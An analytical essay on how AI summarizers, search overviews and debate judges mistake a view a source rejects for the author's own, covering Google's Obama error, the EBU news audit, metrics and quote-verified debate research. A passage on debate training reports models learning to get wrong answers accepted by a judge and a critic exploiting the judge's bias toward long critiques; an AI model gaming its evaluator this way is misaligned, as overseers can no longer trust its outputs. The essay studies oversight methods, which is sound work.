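In May 2024 Google began showing US users AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above its search results. When the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked how many Muslims had been US president, the overview read, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama," according to the news agency AP (2024). Obama is a Christian, and the claim that he is a Muslim is a long-debunked conspiracy theory.

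The overview cited an academic book chapter. *Google takes down incorrect AI answer* (deHahn, 2024) identifies it as "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", written by the historian Rebecca Anne Goetz for a 2016 Oxford University Press collection. AP reports that the chapter only referred to the false theory and didn't make the claim. Neither article describes how Goetz treats the theory, so it is safer to say that she discusses it without accepting it than to say that she wrote the chapter to rebut it. The articles also don't show whether the answer came from a sentence in the chapter or just from its title, where the only sign of doubt is a question mark.

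The overview also cited a Wikipedia page on presidents' religions, which mentions the conspiracy theory. When deHahn's newspaper, The National, entered the same query without the question mark, the overview correctly said that the US had never had a Muslim president. A model's output is partly random, so the punctuation may not have caused the difference.

Google told The National that the overview "violated our policies" and that the company had removed it. Soon afterwards it published a blog post, Google's *AI Overviews*, which discusses other errors but not this one. In the post, Google says that overviews generally don't make things up because they show only information that top web results back up. It says errors usually happen because the system has misread the query, misinterpreted "a nuance of language on the web" or found little good information. Misinterpreted language seems to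 be the best explanation for the Obama answer.

Google made more than a dozen changes, and the post lists some of them, including limits on satire and forum content. None of the listed changes deals with sources that state a view without accepting it. Google also says it found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That isn't an error rate, because an overview can be wrong without violating the policies.

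Google had made a similar mistake years earlier. In *What religion is Barack Obama?* (2016), an Oxford University Press blog post, a historian describes asking Google that question. The box at the top of the results showed "Muslim" in large type. The line from Wikipedia beneath it contradicted that answer. It began "Though Obama is a practicing Christian" and broke off before its main clause.

### Four ways the error could arise

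The simplest explanation is that programs cut attributions to save space. In "Critics argue that the tax falls hardest on the poor", the first three words aren't about the tax, so a program that has to shorten the text may drop them. The shortened sentence then seems to state a fact or the columnist's opinion. The news audit below found answers with the attribution missing, but it doesn't show that a need for brevity caused the omission.

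Splitting is another possibility. Programs often cut long documents into pieces and give a model only some of them. If the objection is in one piece and the reply is in the next, the model may never see the reply. Suppose that the cue, the view and the reply together take up d words, and that the program cuts the text every L words from a random starting point. If d is smaller than L, then

chance that a cut separates them ≈ d / L

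In *Jones v. Goodman*, nearly 140 words run from "Defendants contend" to the court's rejection. The chance that a cut falls between the two is about 28% if a program cuts the opinion every 500 words, and about 47% if it cuts every 300. Letting the pieces overlap lowers the risk.

Losing the neighbouring text probably matters, since Peldszus and Stede's program was much worse at finding objections without it. But that program labelled segments of text rather than summarizing it, so the loss might affect a summarizer more or less.

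Retrieval could cause the error even if every piece contained both sides. A search system ranks passages by how well they match a question, and an objection may match better than the answer to it. The title of Goetz's chapter contains "Muslim" and "president", the main words in Mitchell's question, while the sentence "Obama is a Christian" contains neither. This plausibly explains the Obama error, but Google hasn't confirmed it. AI tools for legal research also retrieve real documents, yet they have credited courts with a litigant's argument.

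The most speculative explanation is that summaries keep an objection and drop the reply because the objection is more vivid. Darwin's "absurd in the highest possible degree" is far more memorable than his reply that the difficulty "can hardly be considered real", and a program that selects striking sentences might keep only the first. None of the cases or audits in this section shows whether this happens.

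### The 2025 audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest relevant audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Typical questions were "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own coverage where possible. The assistants produced the answers in May and June 2025, and journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 of them.

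The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The table shows how often they found each kind, and how an answer that presented a rejected view as the author's might count:

| What the journalists rated | Answers with significant issues | How a rejected view could count |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | The source states the claim but doesn't support it |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | The answer misreports what the source concludes |
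| Accuracy of direct quotes | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotes | The words are right but the speaker is wrong |
| Context | 14% | The answer leaves out the reply |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% | The answer presents the view as fact, or names the wrong holder |
| Editorialization (adding opinions or judgements) | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content | The answer credits the view to the broadcaster |

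One answer can count in several rows, so the percentages can't be added together. A more detailed classification in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) has no category for rejected views either. Crediting an author with a view they reject could fall under "lack of fidelity to sources" or "misleading or incorrect attribution of opinion", but so could many other mistakes. The study therefore can't show how often assistants make this error. Even the 6% for opinion and fact isn't an upper limit, because a journalist might have recorded the error under sourcing or accuracy.

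The individual cases are more informative:

- Copilot's answer to Radio-Canada presented the White House's account of how it calculated tariffs as fact. The journalist who rated it pointed out that several economists had refuted that account.
- Gemini's answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT said that "Critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that Orbán had undermined democracy. SVT had not criticised him.
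- Copilot's answer to Czech Radio drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views, but gave only one of them.
- ChatGPT's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT quoted "balanced and fair", a description of a minerals deal, and credited the words to Ukraine's president. The source correctly named the economy minister.

The tariff answer lost its attribution cue and comes closest to presenting a rejected view as true, but EBU doesn't say whether the article Copilot used also rejected the White House's account. The answer about Orbán kept the word "critics" but included the broadcaster among them, so a program that only checked for a cue would have passed it. The quote about the minerals deal would pass a verbatim check.

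News is also a poor place to look for this error. Reporters usually describe a dispute without taking a side, so a summary can mix up who holds which view without reversing the reporter's own. Assistants would have more chances to make this mistake when summarizing opinion columns and essays.

The share of answers with significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact also varied between broadcasters, from 1% to 17%. Some of that variation probably reflects how well the assistants perform in different languages, but the EBU says the journalists may also have applied the ratings differently.

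### Changes since the audit

The BBC had run a similar study on its own in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant problems over opinion and fact fell from 12% to 3%. This is encouraging, but the later sample had only 237 answers, so 3% is about seven of them. The methods also differed slightly, and the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

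No second international round seems to have appeared. In its press release, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, the error figures in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on the union's campaign for AI rules, still came from the 2025 study.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported the results of a related test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions built on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and the AI summaries above search results did worse, according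 to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

A model that did well on this test would probably also get the Obama question right, because it could recognise the claim as false regardless of its sources. Recognising false claims wouldn't help when the rejected view is true or a matter of opinion. If a columnist wrongly denies that a tax falls hardest on the poor, a summary could describe the tax correctly and still misreport the columnist's view.

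### Why common metrics can miss the error

Researchers often score summaries automatically, and some of the usual methods reward a summary for repeating the objection. One of the oldest is ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. In its simplest form, the score is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

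Suppose the reference is "The author denies that the tax falls hardest on the poor", which has 11 words:

| Summary | Correct? | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The author argues that the tax falls hardest on the poor." | No | 10 | 0.91 |
| "She rejects the claim that poor households pay the most." | Yes | 4 | 0.38 |

The wrong summary scores more than twice as high, because it differs from the reference by only one word. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues note in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) that word-overlap metrics usually agree only weakly with human judgments.

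Entailment is a better basis for scoring a summary. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary faithful only if the source document entails it. By that definition, a summary that credits an author with a view she rejects is unfaithful.

The trouble starts when a program compares the summary with one source sentence at a time and keeps the best result:

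score(s) = maxᵢ P(dᵢ entails s)

Here s is a sentence in the summary and d₁, d₂ and so on are the sentences of the source. If the columnist states the objection in her own voice, as in "The tax falls hardest on the poor", a summary that repeats it gets a score near 1. Her reply can't lower that score, because the formula keeps only the highest value. The correct summary may score lower, since the column may not have a single sentence that contains both the claim and her rejection of it. A sentence-level check should do better when the objection has a cue, because "Critics argue that the tax falls hardest on the poor" doesn't entail that it does.

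Language models can read the whole document before judging a summary, but Koupaee and colleagues write that they still miss many errors, often because the text is fluent. Models were better at explaining the errors when told that a summary was unfaithful. The researchers therefore built a system in which half the models start from the position that a summary is faithful and half from the position that it isn't. The models then debate, and other models decide if they can't agree. This caught more errors than using a single model. It might work especially well on summaries that credit authors with views they reject, because having a model argue against a summary could lead it to find the author's reply.

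The same researchers propose setting aside ambiguous summaries, which are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, before scoring the rest. "The column says that the tax falls hardest on the poor" might be one, since it could mean that the sentence appears in the column or that the columnist believes it. Setting such summaries aside would make the scores more reliable but would also remove some of the summaries most likely to mislead readers about the writer's view.

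Research on summarizing arguments often starts from arguments that people have already sorted by side. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) gave programs sets of arguments that were all for or all against a proposal, such as abandoning school uniforms, so the programs never had to identify which side an argument was on.

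Altemeyer and colleagues scored the results on coverage, the share of the reference points that a set of summaries includes, and on redundancy, how much the summaries repeat one another. A language model's scores correlated well with those of four human annotators, at up to 0.77 for coverage and 0.85 for redundancy. But neither the model nor the annotators had to say whose view a summary stated, so their agreement doesn't show that either would notice a summary that credits an author with a view the author rebuts. Altemeyer and colleagues also mention a 2024 study that did work with argumentative essays but scored its summaries only with standard metrics such as ROUGE.

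### A test with paired texts

None of these audits or metrics isolates the error. A test could do so with pairs of essays that differ only in whether the author accepts a stated view:

1. Write 200 short essays about invented local disputes, so that a model can't use what it already knows.
2. Make two versions of each essay. Both state the same view in the same words and the same place, but the author accepts it in one and rejects it in the other.
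3. Have the program summarize each version in a separate session, with the same instructions.
4. Give each summary to someone who hasn't read the essay. That person records whether the author seems to accept the view or reject it, or whether the summary doesn't show which.

For example, both versions of an essay might say, "The toll will drive shoppers to the next town." The next sentence would be "The traffic counts bear this out" in one and "The traffic counts suggest otherwise" in the other. The rest of the essay has to make sense with either sentence, so its conclusion might be that the council should publish its accounts.

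The main result would be how often summaries of the rejecting versions present the view as the author's. A second measure guards against rewarding a program that calls every view rejected:

D = P(summary shows acceptance | author accepts) − P(summary shows acceptance | author rejects)

A perfect program would score 1, and one that ignored the author's reply would score about 0, whether it treated all views as accepted or all as rejected. The researchers should also report how often summaries left the view out, since a program could avoid the error by never mentioning objections.

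With 200 pairs, 10 errors on the rejecting versions would give an error rate of 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 9%). That estimate is precise enough to tell a rare error from a common one, but not to rank two good programs.

The same essays could test the four explanations, provided the researchers change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
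|---|---|---|
| Compression | Ask for summaries of 100, 50 and 15 words | More errors in shorter summaries |
| Splitting | Cut the text between the view and the reply, or just after both | More errors when the cut separates them |
| Retrieval | Let the program read only the passage that best matches a question, and word the question like the view or like the reply | More errors when the question resembles the view |
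| Vividness | Pair a vivid view with a dull reply, then a dull view with a vivid reply | More errors with the vivid view |

The summaries would also be useful for testing metrics. For each rejecting essay, the researchers could collect one summary that reports the author's position correctly and one that reverses it. A metric that often scored the reversed summary higher would be useless for catching this error, even if it closely matched human ratings of other qualities.

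## Whether debate judges are misled by verified quotes of rejected views

In a quote-verified debate, an accurate quote of an objection gets the "verified" tag even if the author later rejects the objection, and the judge can't check the source.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often judges side with the wrong debater when a verified quote states a view that its source rejects. But other experiments show how heavily judges rely on the tags that mark quotes as verified, what has usually gone wrong when judges choose the wrong answer, and when the opposing debater's speech helps them.

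### The main experiment

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, two copies of a language model argued over a question about a story, one for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Both copies wrote at the same time, so they could respond to each other only in the next round.

The program that tagged debaters' quotes as verified ignored punctuation and capital letters. It accepted any matching string of words, even part of a sentence, so it would verify an objection even if the debater had cut "Critics argue that" from the start.

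The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
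| The whole story | Probably 89% or more | 92.5% |

Human judges in debates did almost as well as people who could read the story. Making the debaters more persuasive, by having a model pick the most convincing of several drafts, made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy.

### How much judges rely on quotes and tags

Khan and colleagues tested what the quotes contributed by having debaters use only quotes, only arguments, or both. A model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers explain that debaters on the wrong side can lie more easily in their own words.

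So on these stories, a quote was better evidence than a debater's explanation of it. This might not be true of an essay that answers objections, where the judge may need an explanation to learn that a quoted sentence is an objection.

The tags themselves also influenced the model judge, but only after the researchers rewrote its instructions. With the first instructions, it gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones. The researchers tested the new version on 150 questions by changing tags from verified to unverified without changing the quotes. The judge's accuracy was low when they changed the correct debater's tags and high when they changed the other debater's.

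The researchers wanted this result because it means inventing quotes doesn't help debaters. But a judge who gives a quote credit for being tagged "verified" will give as much credit to an accurately copied objection as to the author's conclusion. The instructions define "verified" as a direct match but don't mention that a matching sentence may state a view the text rejects.

Human judges probably rely heavily on quotes too. Of the 16 who answered a survey after an early round of the study, 81% said they mostly relied on quotes when deciding.

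### The 161 wrong judgements

In the final human experiment, judges got 161 of 953 judgements wrong. They erred in 12% of debate judgements and 22% of consultancy judgements, which implies roughly 60 errors in debates and 100 in consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories to work out what caused the errors. An error could have more than one cause.

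| Cause | Errors in debates | Errors in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The debater or adviser with the correct answer chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| The correct debater didn't answer the opponent adequately | 26% | Not applicable |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The correct answer was only implied | 14% | 4% |
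| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a wrong adviser | Not applicable | 74% |
| The judge believed a wrong adviser without plausible evidence | Not applicable | 14% |

None of the categories covers quotes of rejected views, but any such cases could be in the first two rows. The researchers write that the story often contained a quote that clearly disproved the opponent's claim, but the correct debater didn't use it. In a debate about an essay, that unused quote might be the author's reply to an objection.

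The table doesn't show how often debaters fail to challenge a misleading quote, because it covers only the debates that judges got wrong. Debaters may also have failed to challenge misleading quotes in debates that judges got right.

The consultancy errors are closer to what happens when someone reads a misleading quote alone. Advisers with the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually didn't get it, and then couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or there wasn't any. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

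### Why stories are an easier test

The main experiments used only science fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges wouldn't already know the answers. These experiments didn't test objections in essays, scientific papers or court opinions.

Stories contain misleading sentences, since characters lie and make mistakes. Khan and colleagues recommend this collection of questions partly because a debater can find many quotes that make the wrong answer look right. But it's often easier to tell whose view a quote states in a story than in an essay like Turing's. One debate is about what a narrator called Corrigan thinks of a man called Gorb. A debater quotes Corrigan's remark "I wasn't buying it", which states Corrigan's own view, and that is the view the question asks about. Story writers rarely spend a page arguing against their own conclusion in their own voice,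 as Turing did with the theological objection.

The same collection includes articles from the magazine *Slate*, which are more like essays. One question is why an author tells a story about his vehicle, and the answer is that he wants to make a point about the economy. The researchers used *Slate* questions to train the human judges and to test one set of debaters, but left them out of the main accuracy figures.

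Later researchers have reused much of this design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adopted the tags and adapted the instructions to judges, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) took its questions from the same collection.

### How much confidence a verified quote deserves

A rough calculation shows why the kind of text matters. Suppose a judge has to decide whether an author concludes A or B, and begins with even odds. A debater can find a quote asserting A in 90% of the texts where A is right, and in 10% of those where it is wrong. If the debater shows such a quote whenever there is one, then

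P(A is right | quote) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that the texts often state views they reject, so that a debater can find a quote asserting A in 50% of the texts where A is wrong:

P(A is right | quote) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

A judge who had learned to trust quotes from stories would still feel 90% sure but would be right only 64% of the time. Ignoring uncertain judgements wouldn't solve this. In Khan and colleagues' debates where judges couldn't ask questions, human judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, but a judge who mistakes an objection for the author's conclusion may be just as confident.

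An opponent can correct this by exposing misleading quotes. If the opponent exposes 80% of them and never discredits a sound one, the debater for A has an unexposed quote in only 10% of the texts where A is wrong (20% of 50%). A judge who sees an unexposed quote can then again be 90% confident that A is right.

More generally, let s be the share of texts with a quote asserting A when A is right, and m the share when A is wrong. Let e be the share of misleading quotes that the opponent exposes, and f the share of sound quotes that the opponent wrongly discredits. For a quote that survives,

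P(A is right | surviving quote) = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + m(1 − e)]

| Situation | s | m | e | f | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text rarely states views it rejects | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| The text often does, and nobody exposes them | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| The opponent exposes half the misleading quotes | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 78% |
| The opponent exposes 80% of them | 90% | 50% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
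| The opponent also discredits half the sound quotes | 90% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the judge also learns very little when the opponent attacks a quote. The opponent would attack a quote in 45% of the texts where A is right and 40% of those where A is wrong, so after an attack A would still have a 53% chance of being right.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation makes several assumptions:

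- The judge knows the rates and applies them correctly.
- The judge recognises when the opponent has exposed a quote.
- The opponent is as likely to expose one misleading quote as another, even if the author's reply is pages away.
- Only quotes for A count.

The last assumption is especially unrealistic, because the debater for B will look for quotes too. Suppose the same rates apply to B, and that whether one side has a quote doesn't affect whether the other does. Both debaters would then have a quote in 9% of the texts that rarely state rejected views (0.9 × 0.1) and in 45% of the texts that often do (0.9 × 0.5). In those cases the quotes cancel out, leaving the judge at even odds. The judge would have to decide from what the debaters say about the quotes, and on the stories, debaters' own arguments were the weaker kind of evidence.

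### Whether an opponent can expose a misleading quote

In the easiest cases, a debater can expose a misleading quote by quoting another line from the same text. If an opponent quotes "no animal or machine can think" as Turing's view, the debater can quote Turing's reply, "I am unable to accept any part of this", which would also get the verified tag. Khan and colleagues encouraged such rebuttals by telling debaters that they would earn points for showing that an opponent's quotes were misleading.

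It's harder for the opponent to show that a view is rejected when the rejection is far from it in the text. In *Jones v. Goodman*, a quote long enough to include both would use up almost a whole turn. The opponent could quote the view and the rejection separately, but the tags wouldn't show that the second quote is a reply to the first.

A dishonest debater could use the same gap to discredit a sound quote. For example, Turing agreed that no set of rules covers every situation. If one debater quoted him saying so, the other could present "I am unable to accept any part of this" as his response, though he was replying to a different objection. Both quotes would get the verified tag. So f, the share of sound quotes that an opponent wrongly discredits, is unlikely to be zero.

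Because both debaters write at the same time, nobody can answer a quote that first appears in the third round. A debater could save a misleading quote until then, although the researchers don't describe anyone doing so.

Adding debate rounds doesn't look like an easy fix. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got clearly worse after the second. Letting human judges question the debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy. Questioning might help more with essays, where a judge could ask directly whether the author agrees with a quoted sentence.

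### Debates about science and law

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used material closer to scientific texts. GPT-4o debaters were given reference sources to cite in arguments about 121 claims on COVID-19, and people judged whether each claim was true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

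In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49% of the time. Debates probably protected judges by giving them the other side, but these figures don't show whether anyone cited a paper for a view it rejects. The judges also had to decide whether a claim was true, rather than whether a paper's authors accept it.

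In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, in which debaters had no hidden text to quote. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real gain, though the final figure is not far above guessing. Consultancy didn't help them. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

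In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models argue both sides of 15 legal appeals that had divided the real judges. Other models decided each case after reading the facts and one argument for each side. The researchers assigned sides at random, so an advocate that won much more than half its cases must have won some through better arguments. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the model deciding the case. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won 63% to over 90% of the time.

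This shows that an advocate's skill can sway a model, but the cases had no agreed right answer, and the experiment didn't include a quote check. Other legal studies, such as *Debate-Feedback* (2025), use debate to predict how courts will rule. But according to *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), simpler courtroom simulations didn't consistently beat asking a model for the outcome directly, perhaps because poor advocates confused the model acting as judge.

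Researchers could test this directly by running quote-verified debates on court opinions in which the wrong answer is a position that the court restates and rejects. For *Jones v. Goodman*, the question could be whether the court accepted that nearly meeting the deadline was enough. The debater for "yes" would have a verified quote that appears to support that answer directly: "substantial compliance with the rule is all that is required". Researchers could measure how much harm such quotes do by comparing these debates with others on the same opinions in which the debaters can't quote the passage that restates the rejected position.

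### Judges who verify and judges who summarize

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on what a judge must do for debate to help. In the paper's version of debate, one model answers a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge can see the whole problem.

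Debate raised judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

The researchers also checked how judges reached their correct verdicts. Some worked through the problem themselves to test what the speakers said, while others mostly repeated it:

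| Judge | Judge verified, consultancy | Judge verified, debate | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges verified less after a critic had spoken. They summarized the critic's disagreement when they should have checked whether it was correct.

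Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the judge verifies and the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In each of these five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show how much each matters.

A debate judge who reads a verified quote and reports it as the author's view is summarizing testimony. The successful judges here worked through the problem themselves, but judges in a quote-verified debate can't do that, because nobody can tell from a single sentence what the rest of an essay concludes. The "verified" tag may make this worse if a judge assumes it means someone has already checked what the essay concludes.

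The critic's first speech produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals added almost nothing. If the same is true of debates about texts, one good objection to a misleading quote might be enough. It might not be true there, because a judge who can't see the text may need the rebuttal to tell whether the objection was fair.

Giving judges a way to say that a quote is accurate but misleading may not be enough either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave model judges a "conflicting" verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out important context, among other cases. The models used such in-between verdicts less than they should have.

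### Training debaters to win

Debaters trained to persuade a judge will learn whatever persuades that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. Training it to play the critic as well kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

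In early runs, however, the critic also exploited a weakness in the judge, which favoured longer critiques. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

Verified quotes of rejected views could be a similar weakness. If these quotes mislead judges, training will reward debaters for finding them, but also opponents for exposing them. The mathematics experiment can't show which side would learn faster, because its debaters had no source text to quote.

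## How to check whose view a quote states

A program can run a verbatim check almost instantly, but finding out whose view a quote states takes some reading. A checker, whether a person or a model, can do it in six steps:

1. Match the words to the source, noting the edition and any ellipsis or square brackets.
2. Find every place where the words occur, including footnotes.
3. Identify the section each occurrence is in, or the opinion if the source is a court decision.
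4. Find the cue that governs the quote, looking back as far as the nearest heading if necessary.
5. Read on until the author replies to the view, then check the abstract or introduction and the conclusion.
6. Record the holder and the author's endorsement separately, and write "unclear" for either one if the text doesn't settle it.

A quote can pass step 1 and still not fully support the claim it is cited for. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), language models had to back up their clinical claims with verbatim quotes. The quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model. Most of the remaining quotes supported only part of a claim, and quotes that contradicted a claim or were irrelevant to it were rare.

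A checker needs to read every match for the quoted words, because a source can use the same words to state different people's views. For example, a court might write "the lease had ended" on page 3 as the tenant's argument and again on page 12 as its own finding. A checker who stopped at page 3 would wrongly report that only the tenant thought so.

How far to read past the quote varies, because the author's reply may be in the next sentence or in another section. If the author discusses a view but declines to judge it, the right entry for endorsement is "leaves it open". "Unclear" is for when the checker can't tell whether the author endorses the view, perhaps because a page is missing or competent readers would disagree.

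The record should also show whether the text names who holds the view, as Mor-Lan and colleagues' labels for news do. Readers can look up a finance minister's statement, but they can't do that when the text credits a view to "some critics".

The checker can then compare the record with what the person quoting claimed. Quoting a view that the author rejects isn't a mistake in itself. For example, it is accurate to write "Turing considers the objection that no machine can think" but not "Turing thought that no machine can think".

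Some recent tools already separate questions in this way. In *CompareDR* (2026), a prompt for checking citations in research reports has a model decide first whether a citation's placement attributes a statement to the source, and then whether the source supports it. The model can answer "insufficient_material", and it gives a separate verdict on whether the statement is true. The prompt covers what the *report* attributes to its source, but not whose view the source was stating.

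### What one, three and six sentences show

Suppose a newspaper column contains this paragraph, and someone quotes sentence 4 as the columnist's view:

1. The council wants to close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays.
2. The street's shopkeepers say that this will ruin them.
3. Their customers come from villages with no bus.
4. A closure would cut Saturday trade by a fifth.
5. The nearest car park is a ten-minute walk away.
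6. Few people will carry a week's shopping that far.
7. But when the council closed the street for a trial in June, Saturday trade rose.
8. The plan should go ahead.

The columnist's reply comes three sentences after the quote. What a checker would record depends on how much of the paragraph they see:

| Sentences seen | Holder | Does the columnist accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| One (4) | Apparently the columnist | Apparently yes |
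| Three (3 to 5) | Apparently the columnist | Apparently yes, with reasons |
| Six (2 to 7) | The shopkeepers | No |

Reading three sentences here is arguably worse than reading one, because the two extra sentences both seem to support the quote and would probably make a checker more confident in the wrong answer. The only sign that the view may be someone else's is the word "Their", which refers to someone mentioned outside the three sentences.

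Human raters in a task from *Where did you get that?* (2025) get exactly this much context. They compare a sentence from a summary with one sentence from the source, shown with the sentences before and after it. They can answer "Unclear", and they answer a separate question about whether the source sentence refutes the summary. Neither option would help with Mill Street. If a summary said that the closure would cut trade, raters would have good reason to answer "Support", because the refutation comes two sentences after the last one they can see.

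If the cue is c sentences before the quote and the reply is r sentences after it, the smallest window that contains both is

c + 1 + r

sentences long. Here that is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The window also has to be in the right place. Sentences 4 to 8 include the reply but not the cue, so a checker could tell that the columnist rejects the view but not who holds it. With sentences 1 to 4 it would be the other way round.

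Even in the full paragraph, sentence 3, about villages with no bus, could be the shopkeepers' point or background from the columnist, and nothing later disputes it. A checker should say that the shopkeepers probably hold this view and that it's unclear whether the columnist agrees.

### The "According to P, s" standard

Researchers who check whether a source supports a statement often use a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed it for text written by language models. Let s be a statement and P the part of a source that the model cites for it. Then

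s is attributable to P if and only if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s"

The hearer interprets s as of a particular time and affirms it with whatever level of confidence the researchers choose. For example, if P says that the musician George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, the hearer would affirm "According to P, George Harrison was 25 years old when his album was released", although P doesn't mention his age.

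If the model wrote only "He was 25 years old", the hearer would first have to work out from the conversation who "he" was and when he was that age. Rashkin and colleagues therefore ask annotators to say whether they can understand the statement before seeing the source, and then to judge whether the source supports all of it. Hiding the source at first keeps annotators from using it to fill in what the statement leaves out.

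Five annotators judged each item. Their agreement on whether the source supported a statement ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. With practice, they took about 73 seconds to judge an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds to judge a summary of a news article.

The test works well when writers state views they accept, but not when they state a view in order to reject it. "According to Turing's paper, no machine can think" could mean that the paper contains this view, which is true, or that Turing held it, which is false. A typical listener could therefore reasonably agree with the sentence or decline to.

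The answer also depends on how much text P includes. The hearer will probably affirm the sentence if P is just the theological objection, but probably won't if P continues to "I am unable to accept any part of this". Since the model being tested chooses P, it could pass by citing too little.

Rashkin and colleagues' instructions to annotators partly solve this. Annotators should mark a statement as not fully attributable if it omits important context. They should also imagine having written the source and "consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation", a rule borrowed from the ethics handbook of the broadcaster NPR. Turing would not have agreed. But if a news article quotes a critic, "the source" could be the reporter or the critic, and they might disagree about the interpretation.

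A clearer test would name the holder and state the author's attitude:

According to P, H holds that s, and the author of P accepts / rejects / partly accepts / leaves open s.

| Quote | Sentence for the hearer to affirm |
|---|---|
| "no animal or machine can think" | According to Turing's paper, people who make the theological objection hold that no machine can think, and Turing rejects this. |
| "substantial compliance with the rule is all that is required" | According to the opinion in *Jones v. Goodman*, the defendants hold that substantial compliance is enough, and the court rejects this. |
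| "We have no power to decide this case." | According to the dissent in *Windsor*, Scalia holds that the Supreme Court has no power to decide the case. |
| "A closure would cut Saturday trade by a fifth." | According to the column, the shopkeepers hold that a closure would cut trade by a fifth, and the columnist rejects this. |

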